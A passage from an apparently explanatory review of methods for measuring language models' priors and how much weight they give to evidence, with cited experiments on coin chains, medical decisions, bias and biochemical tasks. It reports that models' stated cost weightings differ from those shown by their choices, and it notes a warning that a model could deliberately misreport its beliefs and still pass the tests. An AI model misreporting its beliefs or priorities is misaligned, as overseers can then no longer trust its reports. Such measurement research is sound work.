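After 12 rounds, 28% of the original value is left. For chains that started at 5 heads, the average has dropped from 0.25 to 0.07, about the same as in a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, which has a tall peak at each end. A tester could easily conclude that the model has a prior under which most coins are heavily biased, although it used none.

Zhu and Griffiths found the same two-peaked shape with GPT-4. If equal numbers of their chains started from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a model that only repeated proportions would also have filled both ends of the combined histogram equally, so the histogram can't distinguish a real prior from repetition. Cui and Yu did not test that version of GPT-4, and it remains unclear whether its coin prior was real.

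### The starting-point test

The starting-point test compares chains from different first values instead of pooling them. If the model samples from its posterior, the chains' final values should have the same distribution wherever they start. If it repeats proportions, 20% of the chains that start at 2 heads will end at all heads, compared with 80% of those that start at 8. This difference would be clear with 100 chains from each value.

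Cui and Yu ran the test on six models released in 2024, at a temperature of 1 and with starting counts between 0 and 10 heads.

| Model | Does the starting value matter? | Where the coin chains end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | All heads or all tails, in proportion to the starting value |
| GPT-4o | No | Almost entirely at all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | Towards all tails |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | A bell shape around one half |
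| Claude 3 Haiku | No | A bell shape around one half |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | Mostly low proportions of heads |

GPT-4o-mini clearly failed. The share of its chains that ended at all heads rose with the starting value, just as the calculation predicts for a model that repeats the proportion it is given.

GPT-4o passed, but its result is no more believable. It avoided predicting 0 heads even after ten tails, so its chains could leave 0 heads and eventually got stuck at all heads. Gemma avoided predicting all heads, so its chains got stuck at 0 heads instead. Cui and Yu attribute GPT-4o's result to the repeated prompting rather than to a belief about coins. A tester should therefore read some individual chains as well as compare their final distributions.

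All six models passed on lifespans, but the test is weaker here than it looks, because a model that just repeated the man's present age as its estimate of his lifespan would pass too. The program would draw each new age from below the last one, so every chain would sink towards an age of 1 from any starting value. The tested models gave plausible lifespans, which rules out this explanation for their results.

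Chains can also fail to converge when the model is sampling correctly. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves that chains converge to the prior, provided that a chain can get from any answer to any other. If neither of two answers ever produces evidence compatible with the other, even a perfect Bayesian sampler stays at the answer it started with. If such evidence is rare, the chain converges slowly, and 12 rounds may be too few. The tester should run longer chains before rejecting the result.

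### What passing does not prove

The same work by Griffiths and Kalish explains why a distribution can be independent of the starting value and still differ from the prior. They compared learners who sample from their posterior with learners who always choose the most probable answer. In their example, each learner hears one utterance about an object and decides which of two languages the speaker used. Suppose the languages agree about half the objects, speakers make an error 5% of the time, and the learners' prior gives the first language a probability of 60%. When learners sample, 60% of the chains end at the first language, which matches the prior.

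With learners who choose the most probable answer, about 95% do. The influence of the starting language shrinks by more than half in each round, so these chains would pass the starting-point test easily. But any prior between 50% and 95% leads to the same result, so the chains show which language the learners favour but not how strongly. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, similarly describe how passing a language from learner to learner can turn a weak bias into a strong regularity.

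Something similar happens when a model reports an average instead of sampling. Suppose its real prior for a coin is Beta(5,5) and it always predicts the average of its posterior. After ten tails it predicts 25 heads in 100, and after ten heads it predicts 75, so its chains never get stuck at the ends. The influence of the starting value halves each round, but the chains settle into a distribution that is too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.09 instead of the real prior's 0.15. A tester who fitted a Beta distribution to the result would get Beta(15,15), which carries the weight of 30 flips, while the real prior carries the weight of 10. The bell shapes from the two Claude models could be real priors or priors narrowed in this way.

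For lifespans, the error could be even larger. If a model always answered with the median from the 2024 life table, it would estimate a lifespan of about 81 years for a man of 18 and longer ones for older men. The final histogram would contain almost no deaths before 81, although half the men who reach 18 die before that age.

The simplest way to detect this problem is to send one prompt 100 times. If the model answers 80 or 81 almost every time it reads about an 18-year-old, it isn't sampling from any reasonable posterior. The chains may still show roughly where its prior is centred, but not how wide it is. (Abaskohi and colleagues' results suggest that this will happen often.)

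Convergence also does not show that a model applies Bayes' rule. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, researchers have observed similar dynamics in chains of learners that used gradient-based optimization, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. Imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough to produce these dynamics. It is therefore best to treat the prior from a set of chains as a hypothesis about the model and test it on decisions that were not part of the chains.

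### Do stated probabilities guide decisions?

If a hospital asks a model for the probability that a patient has heart disease, the model could produce that number and its diagnosis in unrelated ways, so the number may not explain the diagnosis. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed two tests of whether the two are related. The tests require only the model's text answers and the true diagnoses, and they don't assume that any particular error is worse than another. They apply to probabilities for individual patients, which are posteriors, so they check the prior together with the model's use of the evidence.

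Let $x$ be the patient's record, $p(x)$ the model's stated probability of disease and $a$ its action. Let $\theta$ be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The first test is whether

$$a \perp \theta \mid p(x)$$

If a model bases its diagnoses only on the probability it states, then among patients given the same probability, those it diagnoses with the disease should be no more likely to have it than the others. Suppose that a model gives 100 patients a probability of 30%, and 30 of them are ill, so the stated probability is perfectly calibrated. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the patients, of whom 18 are ill, and finds the other 60 healthy, of whom 12 are ill. Since 45% of the first group and 20% of the second are ill, the model's diagnoses used information that its stated probability left out.

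Yamin and colleagues derived this condition from a broad description of a nearly rational decision-maker, who chooses the probability $q_a$ of each action to maximize

$$\sum_a q_a \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid x)\,u(a,\theta) - C(q)$$

The first term is the expected value of the actions, and $C(q)$ allows for randomness, caution or attachment to a default policy. The record $x$ affects the decision only through the probabilities. Patients with the same stated probability therefore have the same chance of receiving each action, and any difference in how the decision-maker treats them is due to chance.

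A program that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues added another. As the stated probability of disease rises, choices should move towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. Let $d_a = u(a,1) - u(a,0)$ be the extra value of action $a$ when the disease is present. For any two stated probabilities $p < p'$, the condition is

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

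Nobody knows the values $d_a$ for a language model, so a computer searches for values that satisfy the condition. The choices are strictly monotone if the left side is smaller than the right side whenever the mix of actions changes.

The experiment's four tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease from electrocardiogram data, diabetes from health records, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The first two used real datasets, and the other two used probability models built by a pediatrician. For each task, the researchers drew 200 cases and repeated each five times. They asked for the probability and the action in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other. For the action, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

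The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, which gave 16 pairs of model and task. All 16 failed the first test. To measure how large the failures were, they trained a separate program to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and then from both the probability and the action.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the action | 95% interval | Tasks with strictly monotone choices |
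|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

The failures were small on average for every model except Llama, but their size varied widely between tasks. For DeepSeek, adding the action reduced the error by 22% on heart disease and slightly increased it on crying. On fever, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed the statistical test even though its actions did not improve the predictions. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the failures.

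On the second test, 9 of the 16 pairs were strictly monotone. Six more were consistent with choices that stay level or rise, and the remaining pair, Llama on fever, violated the condition. No model was strictly monotone on diabetes.

Random variation in the number a model states can make it fail the first test, which affects what a hospital should conclude from a failure. The model's action may reflect its usual assessment of the patient better than a single stated number does. Averaging several stated numbers before the test would reduce this problem.

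The model may also treat some patients differently for good reasons. Suppose it defers more often for frail patients because a wrong diagnosis would harm them more. If frail patients are also ill more often, its deferrals will carry information about illness and the model will fail the check. Yamin and colleagues exclude such preferences from their description of the decision-maker and count this information as belief, because observers cannot distinguish such preferences from beliefs.

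The second test is very lenient because its search for suitable values tries every ordering of the actions. A model could pass even if it ruled out disease more often as its stated probability of disease rose. A hospital knows which direction is correct, so it should require the model's decisions to change in that direction.

Passing both tests shows that some nearly rational decision-maker with these beliefs could have made the same choices. Yamin and colleagues prove that this kind of data cannot support a stronger conclusion without assumptions about the model's preferences. They also warn that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

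### Do the probabilities agree with each other?

A model's stated probabilities should also be consistent before any decision enters the picture. Yamin and colleagues checked this with the law of iterated expectation. Take some attribute $z$ that the prompt leaves out, such as whether the patient smokes, and divide its possible values into groups $B_1, \dots, B_k$. Then

$$p(\theta \mid x) = \sum_j p(\theta \mid x, z \in B_j)\,p(z \in B_j \mid x)$$

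Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 40% if the patient smokes and 10% if not, and puts the chance that the patient smokes at 50%. When the prompt doesn't mention smoking, its estimate should be 25%. If it is 15% instead, no single set of probabilities fits all the model's answers.

The language models usually had much larger errors than a conventional statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and no language model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this check. The check is useful for finding priors because it compares the base rate a model uses when information is missing with the rates it gives for the groups.

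The researchers also told the model that they would score its probability by squared error, a rule that rewards honest reports. For both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek, this changed the answers about as much as repeating the original question did. Llama's answers changed much more, so a probability elicited from it with one prompt may not hold for another.

### Group associations that direct questions miss

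Developers train models to avoid stereotypes in their answers, so direct questions are an unreliable way to find priors about groups of people. GPT-4 chose "not enough info" for 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, the stereotype benchmark that Cheng and colleagues used. A tester who asked only those questions would have found almost no evidence of such priors.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, reported that result and then gave GPT-4 a less direct task, writing "black" or "white" beside each word in a list. In one typical response, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". The score adds the share of "white" words that are pleasant to the share of "black" words that are unpleasant, then subtracts 1. Random pairing scores about 0, and this response scores the maximum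 of 1.

To test whether the word associations carry over to decisions, the researchers wrote a matching decision task for each stereotype. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It was more likely to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. Across eight models, the decisions showed statistically significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the word task. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts.

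Bai and colleagues deliberately made these decisions comparative because psychologists have found that comparing people reveals implicit bias better than assessing them separately. This makes the test sensitive but limits what a bank can infer from it. When a prompt gives no good reason to prefer either person, even a slight association can decide who gets which job. A lender that assesses each application separately, with full financial records, needs to repeat the test under those conditions.

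*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) compared direct questions with the behaviour of simulated people. A model wrote a character with a given gender, ethnicity or political outlook. It then decided as that character whether to evacuate before a possible flood, join a protest against official advice, share a negative article about a political opponent, or train as an astronaut or a plumber. The researchers created 100 characters for each group in each scenario and measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of a given choice.

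With GPT-4o, the gap averaged 55 percentage points and was significant in 11 of 12 combinations of scenario and type of group. In the protest scenario, 99 of 100 Asian characters followed the official advice, while none of the Black or Native American characters did. In the direct version, the researchers described someone who had made the choice and asked which group the person most likely belonged to. The gap in this version averaged 8 points and was significant in only 1 of 12 combinations.

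Older OpenAI models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-3 had significant gaps in all 12 combinations when asked directly, but in only 2 of 12 when it played characters. The later models had learned to avoid stereotypes in direct answers but still showed them in simulated decisions. Li and colleagues suggest that greater capability may have caused part of the change, since most GPT-3 characters made the same choice whatever their description.

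The contrast between the answers to direct questions and the characters' actions is somewhat exaggerated, because the questions allowed the answer "unknown" while the characters had to choose. The characters' descriptions also contained part of the result, because the model had to state in them how likely the person would be to evacuate and under what circumstances. Without that instruction, GPT-4o's choices in the flood scenario showed no significant differences by gender or ethnicity. The stereotype therefore seems to have entered mainly when the model wrote the character, so a tester should check such intermediate text as well as the final decision.

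These characters' choices also didn't fit a single set of beliefs about people. On average, 73% of the characters with a specified gender evacuated, compared with 39% of those with a specified political outlook. Anyone can be described by either trait, so such a large difference suggests that the model gave too much weight to whichever one the prompt mentioned.

Asking a model to criticize its own answer may expose an association that the original question did not. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed one of Bai and colleagues' word tasks, then pointed out the bias in its answer when asked "could you be wrong?" A single example can't show how often this works or whether it would change the model's next decision.

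### Inferring costs from choices

When a model diagnoses too many people with a disease, the cause may be a prior that is too high or a strong preference for avoiding missed cases. It helps to change the stakes in the prompt, or to work backwards from the model's choices to the weights on missed cases and false alarms that would explain them. Yamin and several of the same colleagues took the second approach with the same four medical tasks.

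Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, assigned a cost $c_{FP}$ to a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ to a missed case and $c_{\text{defer}}$ to deferring. If the probability of disease is $p$, the expected cost of diagnosing it is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and the expected cost of ruling it out is $p\,c_{FN}$. Diagnosing is therefore better than ruling out when

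$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%. Deferring is best when its expected loss is lower than that of either other option.

Choices alone don't reveal the losses a model assigns to different errors. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease, rather than ruling it out, in patients whose true risk is 25%. If it also states a risk of 25%, its choice makes sense only if a missed case is at least three times as bad as a false alarm. If it states 60%, the choice makes sense even if a missed case is somewhat less bad than a false alarm, so the overestimated risk may be the only problem. The researchers therefore elicited each probability separately. They then used a standard statistical model of choice, in which actions with lower expected losses are more likely but not certain, to find the losses that best fitted the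 decisions. This identifies only the ratios between losses, because doubling all of them can leave the choices unchanged.

They also asked the models what costs they would use and calculated how often each set of costs, combined with the stated probabilities, predicted the model's actual decision.

| Model | Costs that the model stated | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
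|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

All the models overstated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, compared with the weighting inferred from their choices. The comparison favours the inferred weighting, since the researchers fitted it to these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on some tasks, which makes their decisions easy to predict but doesn't show that they weigh the two errors carefully. Still, for three of the four models, the gap is wide enough that a hospital shouldn't rely on their own accounts of their priorities.

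The last column shows that the model's decisions followed much more closely from a probability it had stated earlier when the prompt included that number. A developer who wants decisions to depend on an explicit probability can have the system calculate it first and then pass it to the step that decides.

However, including a probability also changed the models' apparent costs, and they became less willing to defer. The researchers gave the models the correct probabilities and predicted how much their decisions would improve. Predictions that assumed the costs stayed the same had a weak negative correlation with the real improvements (−0.26), while predictions that allowed the costs to change had a correlation of 0.75. So a developer who adds a correct disease rate to a prompt may change how the model weighs errors as well as its prior, and should measure both afterwards.

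These estimates depend on the stated probabilities, which had failed the first belief test in all 16 pairs. Yamin and colleagues added random errors that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the median cost ratios shifted by at most 2.5%, so small random errors are not a serious problem. But if a model consistently stated probabilities below the ones it acted on, the method would wrongly attribute part of the effect of its beliefs to a preference for avoiding missed cases.

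### The checks in order

A tester can save money by starting with the cheapest checks, because an early failure may make the later ones pointless.

1. **Repeat one prompt 100 times.** If the answers barely vary on a question with a wide range of reasonable answers, the model is giving a best guess. Chains may show the centre of its prior but will make the prior look too narrow.
2. **Run chains from low and high starting values.** If the final distributions differ, run longer chains. If they still differ, the result is not a usable prior.
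3. **Read some of the chains.** If they get stuck at an extreme, the distribution probably comes from the procedure, even when every starting value leads there.
4. **Predict the model's answers to new cases.** An elicited prior that predicts them no better than a uniform one does not explain the model's judgments outside the chains.
5. **Compare stated probabilities with actions.** If the actions contain extra information about the outcome, average several statements and test again. If the failure remains, audit the decisions themselves, because the stated probabilities leave out something that affects them. If the choices do not move in the right direction as the probability rises, the probability cannot serve as an explanation of the decision.
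6. **Change only the group in realistic cases.** A difference in decisions that direct questions did not reveal means that the system needs an audit of its decisions, including any descriptions of people that it writes along the way.
7. **Change the costs of errors and leave the facts alone.** If the stated probability changes, the model is mixing preferences into its beliefs. If the probability is accurate and stable but the decisions are still unsuitable, the costs need correcting and the prior does not.

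## How to measure the weight of a belief against new evidence

The weight of a belief is the number of new observations it counts for, and how far a model revises its estimate when new facts arrive depends on this weight. Suppose one person has seen one head in two flips of a coin and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both started by thinking every possible bias equally likely, both now give heads a probability of 0.5. After one more head, the first person should move to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. Two language models with the same estimate can also differ in how far they revise it.

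### The weight from one revision

Suppose a prior estimate $p_0$ counts for $w$ observations, and $m$ new coin flips arrive, of which a share $\kappa$ are heads. The revised estimate $p_1$ is the average of the two, weighted by their numbers:

$$p_1 = \frac{w\,p_0 + m\,\kappa}{w + m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{m\,(\kappa - p_1)}{p_1 - p_0}$$

If a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 and moves to 0.6 after seeing 8 heads in 10 flips, its prior has a weight of 10 × (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.6 − 0.5), or 20. The model updated as if it had already seen 10 heads in 20 flips, since adding the new flips gives 18 heads in 30, or 0.6. If it had moved to 0.75, the weight would have been 2.

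This calculation needs only two answers, but it is sensitive to rounding. A move from 0.5 to 0.51 implies a weight of 290, while a move to 0.52 implies 140. The formula also assumes that the model reports its real estimates. If a model always reported a number halfway between its real estimate and 0.5, it would report an estimate of 0.6 as 0.55, and the formula would give a weight of 50 instead of 20.

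### The weight from several revisions

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, reduced the second problem by varying the old evidence as well as the new. They put old flips with a share $\pi$ of heads into the prompt, added $m$ new flips with a share $\kappa$ of heads, and recorded the model's estimate. After repeating this for several values of both shares, they fitted a straight-line relationship:

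$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

The slope $a$ measures how much the final estimate still depends on the old evidence, and $S$ measures how much it depends on the new. The weight of the old belief is

$$w = \frac{m\,a}{S}$$

An ideal observer shows why this works. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior, which counts as two extra coin flips, one of them heads, and then sees 64 old flips followed by 16 new ones. Its predictions are easy to calculate by hand.

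| Heads in the 64 old flips | Heads in the 16 new flips | Probability of heads on the next flip |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12 | 45/82 = 0.549 |
| 32 | 4 | 37/82 = 0.451 |
| 16 | 12 | 29/82 = 0.354 |

Raising the share of heads in the new flips from 25% to 75% raises the prediction by 0.098, so the slope $S$ is 0.098/0.5, or 0.195. Raising the share in the old flips from 25% to 50% raises the prediction by 0.195, so the slope $a$ is 0.195/0.25, or 0.78. The weight is then 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64, which is the number of old flips. If a model moved every estimate halfway to 0.5, both slopes would halve and the weight would still be 64.

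### What 64 observations were worth

Li and colleagues applied this method to nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed the flips one by one, and others gave only the totals, such as 27 heads and 37 tails. An ideal observer needs only the totals, so both versions should carry the weight of 64 observations. The researchers then added 16 new flips, with 25% or 75% heads, and asked the model for an estimate without letting it write anything first. They used two questions with the same Bayesian answer: the probability that the next flip is heads, and the expected number of heads in the next 100.

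| Model | Listed, next flip | Summarized, next flip | Listed, next 100 | Summarized, next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 22 | 25 | 65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32 | 13 | 40 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21 | 13 | 46 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 13 | unreadable | unreadable |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 23 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
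| Qwen3.5 397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

The models treated the 64 observations as if they were only 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them, and as if they were 9 to 151 when it summarized them. Larger models came no closer to the right weight. The values were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. When asked about the next flip, these three gave the listed and summarized observations nearly the same weight, but it was only a third to a half of the right weight.

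The researchers also made a comparison that needs no regression. They picked pairs of prompts, one with a list and one with a summary, for which a model's current estimates differed by less than two percentage points, and added the same 16 flips to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far. In Qwen3.8 27B, the one based on the list moved 2.5 times as far. A developer can't correct for this with a fixed multiplier, because the direction of the error depends on the model. (Agents that pass each other summaries instead of full records face the same problem.)

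Some of these weights are averages over very different answers. After the largest models had read a summary and then new flips, some of their replies about the next 100 flips pooled the two sets of counts, while others just repeated the original proportion. Qwen3 235B repeated it in 74% of its replies. Its weight of 100 for the summary describes almost none of its individual replies, so a tester should look at the spread of answers before reporting a single weight.

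### Writing out the counts first

The errors nearly disappeared when models could reason before answering. Li and colleagues tested this by asking three of the models, Qwen3.8 27B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.5 122B, the question about the next flip. Without reasoning, the models gave the 64 observations the weight of 17 to 30 observations when shown a list and 16 to 107 when shown a summary. With reasoning, they gave them the weight of 58 to 67 in both forms. In 94% to 99% of the reasoning texts written after new flips arrived, the model wrote down the old and new counts, added them and calculated one proportion from the total.

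Models can also make mistakes when they count observations. After a list of 64 flips, only 64% to 79% of the final answers matched the correct total, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. The models almost always used the number they had written. When Qwen3.8 27B miscounted in a way that changed the answer, it followed the wrong count in 179 of 183 cases. Reasoning about a list also took 2.3 to 2.8 times as many tokens as reasoning about its summary. A developer who needs the right weight can avoid both problems by having ordinary software count the observations and giving the model the totals.

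The results for three commercial models were better, though the researchers had to use a different prompt format and could see only the replies. Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 flips as 58 to 64 observations, whether they were listed or summarized. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning users can't switch off, treated them as 66 in both forms. GPT-6 Sol treated the list as 67 to 72 observations but the summary as only 39 to 49.

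Li and colleagues think that the models work out the weight from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. Two further experiments fit this explanation. The researchers hid the first 48 flips of a list from Llama 3.1 8B only when it answered, so it had processed the later flips with those 48 in view. The list's weight fell to 29% of its previous value, and its effect on the estimate fell to 34%.

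In the other experiment, researchers directly changed a model's internal activity so that it gave the answer it would normally give after a different list. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new flips removed most of this artificial belief, while a neutral passage about a library left it in place. But in Qwen3.8 27B, the artificial belief lasted about as well as a natural one, so the explanation may not hold for every model design.

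### Beliefs that come from training

All these weights belong to beliefs that the researchers put into the prompt or the model's internal activity. A doctor or banker will often care more about what the model learned in training, such as how common a disease is. If the prompt contains no old evidence, the only slope left to measure is $S$. For an ideal observer whose prior counts for $w_0$ observations, it equals $m/(w_0 + m)$, which gives

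$$w_0 = \frac{m\,(1 - S)}{S}$$

Li and colleagues calculated the weight of a model's prior about coins. For Llama 3.1 8B, the prior was worth 887 flips based on the model's stated estimates, but only 14 based on the probability it gave to heads as the next word. The larger figure probably doesn't reflect a strong conviction about coins, because Llama's stated estimates also barely changed with the proportion of heads in a list of 64 flips. The model seems to make little use of any list when asked for an estimate. With only one slope, the method can't distinguish a heavy prior from a question that makes the model ignore the data.

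Measuring a trained belief properly would therefore require varying the belief as well as the evidence. In the care home example, 40 of 200 men aged 80 died within a year, while the national rate is 5.4%. The tester asks the model for the national rate in one conversation. In another, the tester gives only the home's figures and asks for a resident's risk of dying next year. The second prompt omits the national rate because stating it would turn it into a belief set by the prompt. If the model answers 5.4% and then 12%, the formula for a single revision gives a weight of about 242.

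The tester then changes the number of deaths. If the weight stays the same, the answer should be about 7% for 20 deaths and about 17% for 60. If the answers don't follow a straight line, for example because the model stops using the national rate once the home looks unusual, no single weight describes them. To find the missing slope $a$, the tester repeats the exercise with men of other ages, for whom the model gives other national rates.

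Unlike coin flips, outcomes in real cases can also depend on one another. If one flu outbreak killed many of the residents, the 200 outcomes are weaker evidence than 200 independent observations would be, and a sensible estimate should move less. A tester must decide what the right weight would be before calling the measured one wrong.

Nobody appears to have tested whether beliefs from fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) carry as much weight as the evidence behind them warrants. Li and colleagues suggest training two copies of a model to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble observations and the other directly on the target probability, then giving both the same new data that contradicts the prediction.

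### Do models learn from a prompt by Bayesian inference?

These results bear on an older dispute about how models learn from their prompts. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposed that a model infers a hidden concept behind the text, using each example in the prompt as evidence. If models did this exactly, a weight measured with one question would hold for every other question.

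In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that a model may start with a poor prior about a coin, but that enough flips in the prompt can correct it. Li and colleagues reported that actual outcomes outweighed a bias stated in words in their experiments. To fit the predictions of every model they studied, Gupta and colleagues had to give earlier flips less weight than recent ones. This discounting limits how much weight a belief can gain. If each new flip cuts the weight of all earlier flips by 10%, even an endless record carries only the weight of 10 fresh flips, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10.

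The main rival explanation is copying, in which some parts of a model find earlier places where the current word appeared and predict whatever followed it there. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues compared the two explanations using Llama 3.1 8B in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026). They arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring and generated long texts in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. They then mixed texts from both arrangements. If the model were only copying, its internal activity should have shown a single blend of the two arrangements, but the researchers could recover each one separately.

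Kowalyshyn and colleagues also transplanted internal activity from a run on one arrangement into a run on the other. The predictions shifted towards the first arrangement, including for pairs of neighbours that never appeared in the model's input. The shift for those unseen pairs appeared only in later layers, which suggests that copying still matters. They concluded that the model probably infers structure and copies at the same time. Their evidence comes from one small model and an artificial task, so it reveals little about how a current model weighs a medical record.

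A tester can measure a weight without settling this dispute, because the weight describes behaviour whatever produces it. But the dispute affects how far one measurement generalizes. The weights in the table depend so much on the question that it is safer to measure the weight for each kind of question a system will face.

### The martingale test

The methods so far require evidence that comes in countable units. The martingale property provides a test without that requirement. It says that the average of a rational agent's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, equals its current estimate:

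$$E[\,b_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at time } t\,] = b_t$$

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease and is waiting for a test that has a 40% chance of coming back positive. A positive result would raise the estimate to 60% and a negative one would lower it to 10%. The average of these, weighted by probability, is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, which matches the current estimate. If the average were 35%, the doctor would already expect the estimate to rise and should have raised it before seeing the result. The doctor may be able to predict the size of the next change, but should not expect the estimate to rise or fall on average.

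Suppose a model moves to 75% after a positive result and 0% after a negative one. The average is still 30%, so this step shows no problem. But only 60% of patients with positive results and 10% of those with negative results are ill. When the true diagnoses arrive, the high estimates fall by 15 points on average and the low ones rise by 10. The martingale score is the slope of these changes against the earlier estimates, here −25/75, or about −0.33. If the model had moved only to 45% and 20%, its high estimates would later rise by 15 points on average and its low ones fall by 10, for a score of +1. A negative score therefore indicates overreaction to evidence, and a positive one indicates entrenchment, or updating too little from the prior.

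In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the Bayesian account and reported that language models violate this property. Passing would not have proved the account right, because a model that never changed its estimate would also pass.

The score has a practical flaw that matters for any audit. Measured beliefs contain random errors. A reading that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one, so even a perfectly rational agent gets a negative score. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, demonstrated this with a simulated rational agent, whose score was −0.035 instead of zero. Their correction uses the belief from one step earlier, whose error doesn't affect the change being studied:

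$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1} - b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

With this formula, the simulated agent scored +0.002, which is zero within the margin of error. The correction works only if the errors at different steps are independent, so it won't help if whoever reads the beliefs makes the same mistake every time.

Akke and colleagues used a second measure, which compares how much beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. In the example of the rational doctor, the initial belief is the pair of probabilities (0.3, 0.7), and its uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of their squares, or 0.42. After the test, uncertainty averages 0.30, a reduction of 0.12. The average movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in both probabilities, is also 0.12. For a rational agent the two are equal on average, and extra movement is a sign of overreaction.

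### Overreaction in biochemical experiments

Akke and colleagues applied both measures to a task where models have relevant knowledge and receive a small amount of noisy data. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose which experiments to run to find the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions. They did this over ten rounds, seeing each round's results before choosing again. The results came from seven existing datasets. Some prompts gave the real chemical names, others replaced most of them with generic labels, and "blind" prompts disguised the whole task as a choice among things like cars, animals and trees.

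Akke and colleagues had a second language model read each model's reasoning text and estimate how strongly that model believed each ingredient belonged to the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and the two measures agreed well, with a correlation of 0.76. They left out one dataset, on mixtures of metals, because the models' beliefs about it were too hard to measure.

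The models overreacted to new data on all the remaining datasets and with all three kinds of prompt. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds, which isn't wrong in itself, because the first results are usually the most informative. The chemical names gave an average advantage of about one round of experiments, but the 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6 rounds. The language models did not clearly beat the average of the conventional statistical methods in any setup.

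A poor prior could produce a negative score, as overreaction does. The martingale property holds on average over the cases an agent expects, and real datasets may not match those expectations. If a model wrongly favours a certain catalyst, rational updating will lower its estimate and make the score negative. The blind prompts make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because they gave the model no chemistry to be mistaken about and the researchers shuffled the labels between runs.

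Overreaction also didn't make the models adventurous. They kept choosing experiments close to those already listed in the prompt, even though 92% of their reasoning texts mentioned exploring. When the researchers removed the list of past results and let a statistical program learn from them instead, the models explored more, though the effect on their overall performance was unclear. This suggests that developers should sometimes keep raw data out of the prompt. (Training models to update better is another option.)

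### When the prior wins and when the latest evidence wins

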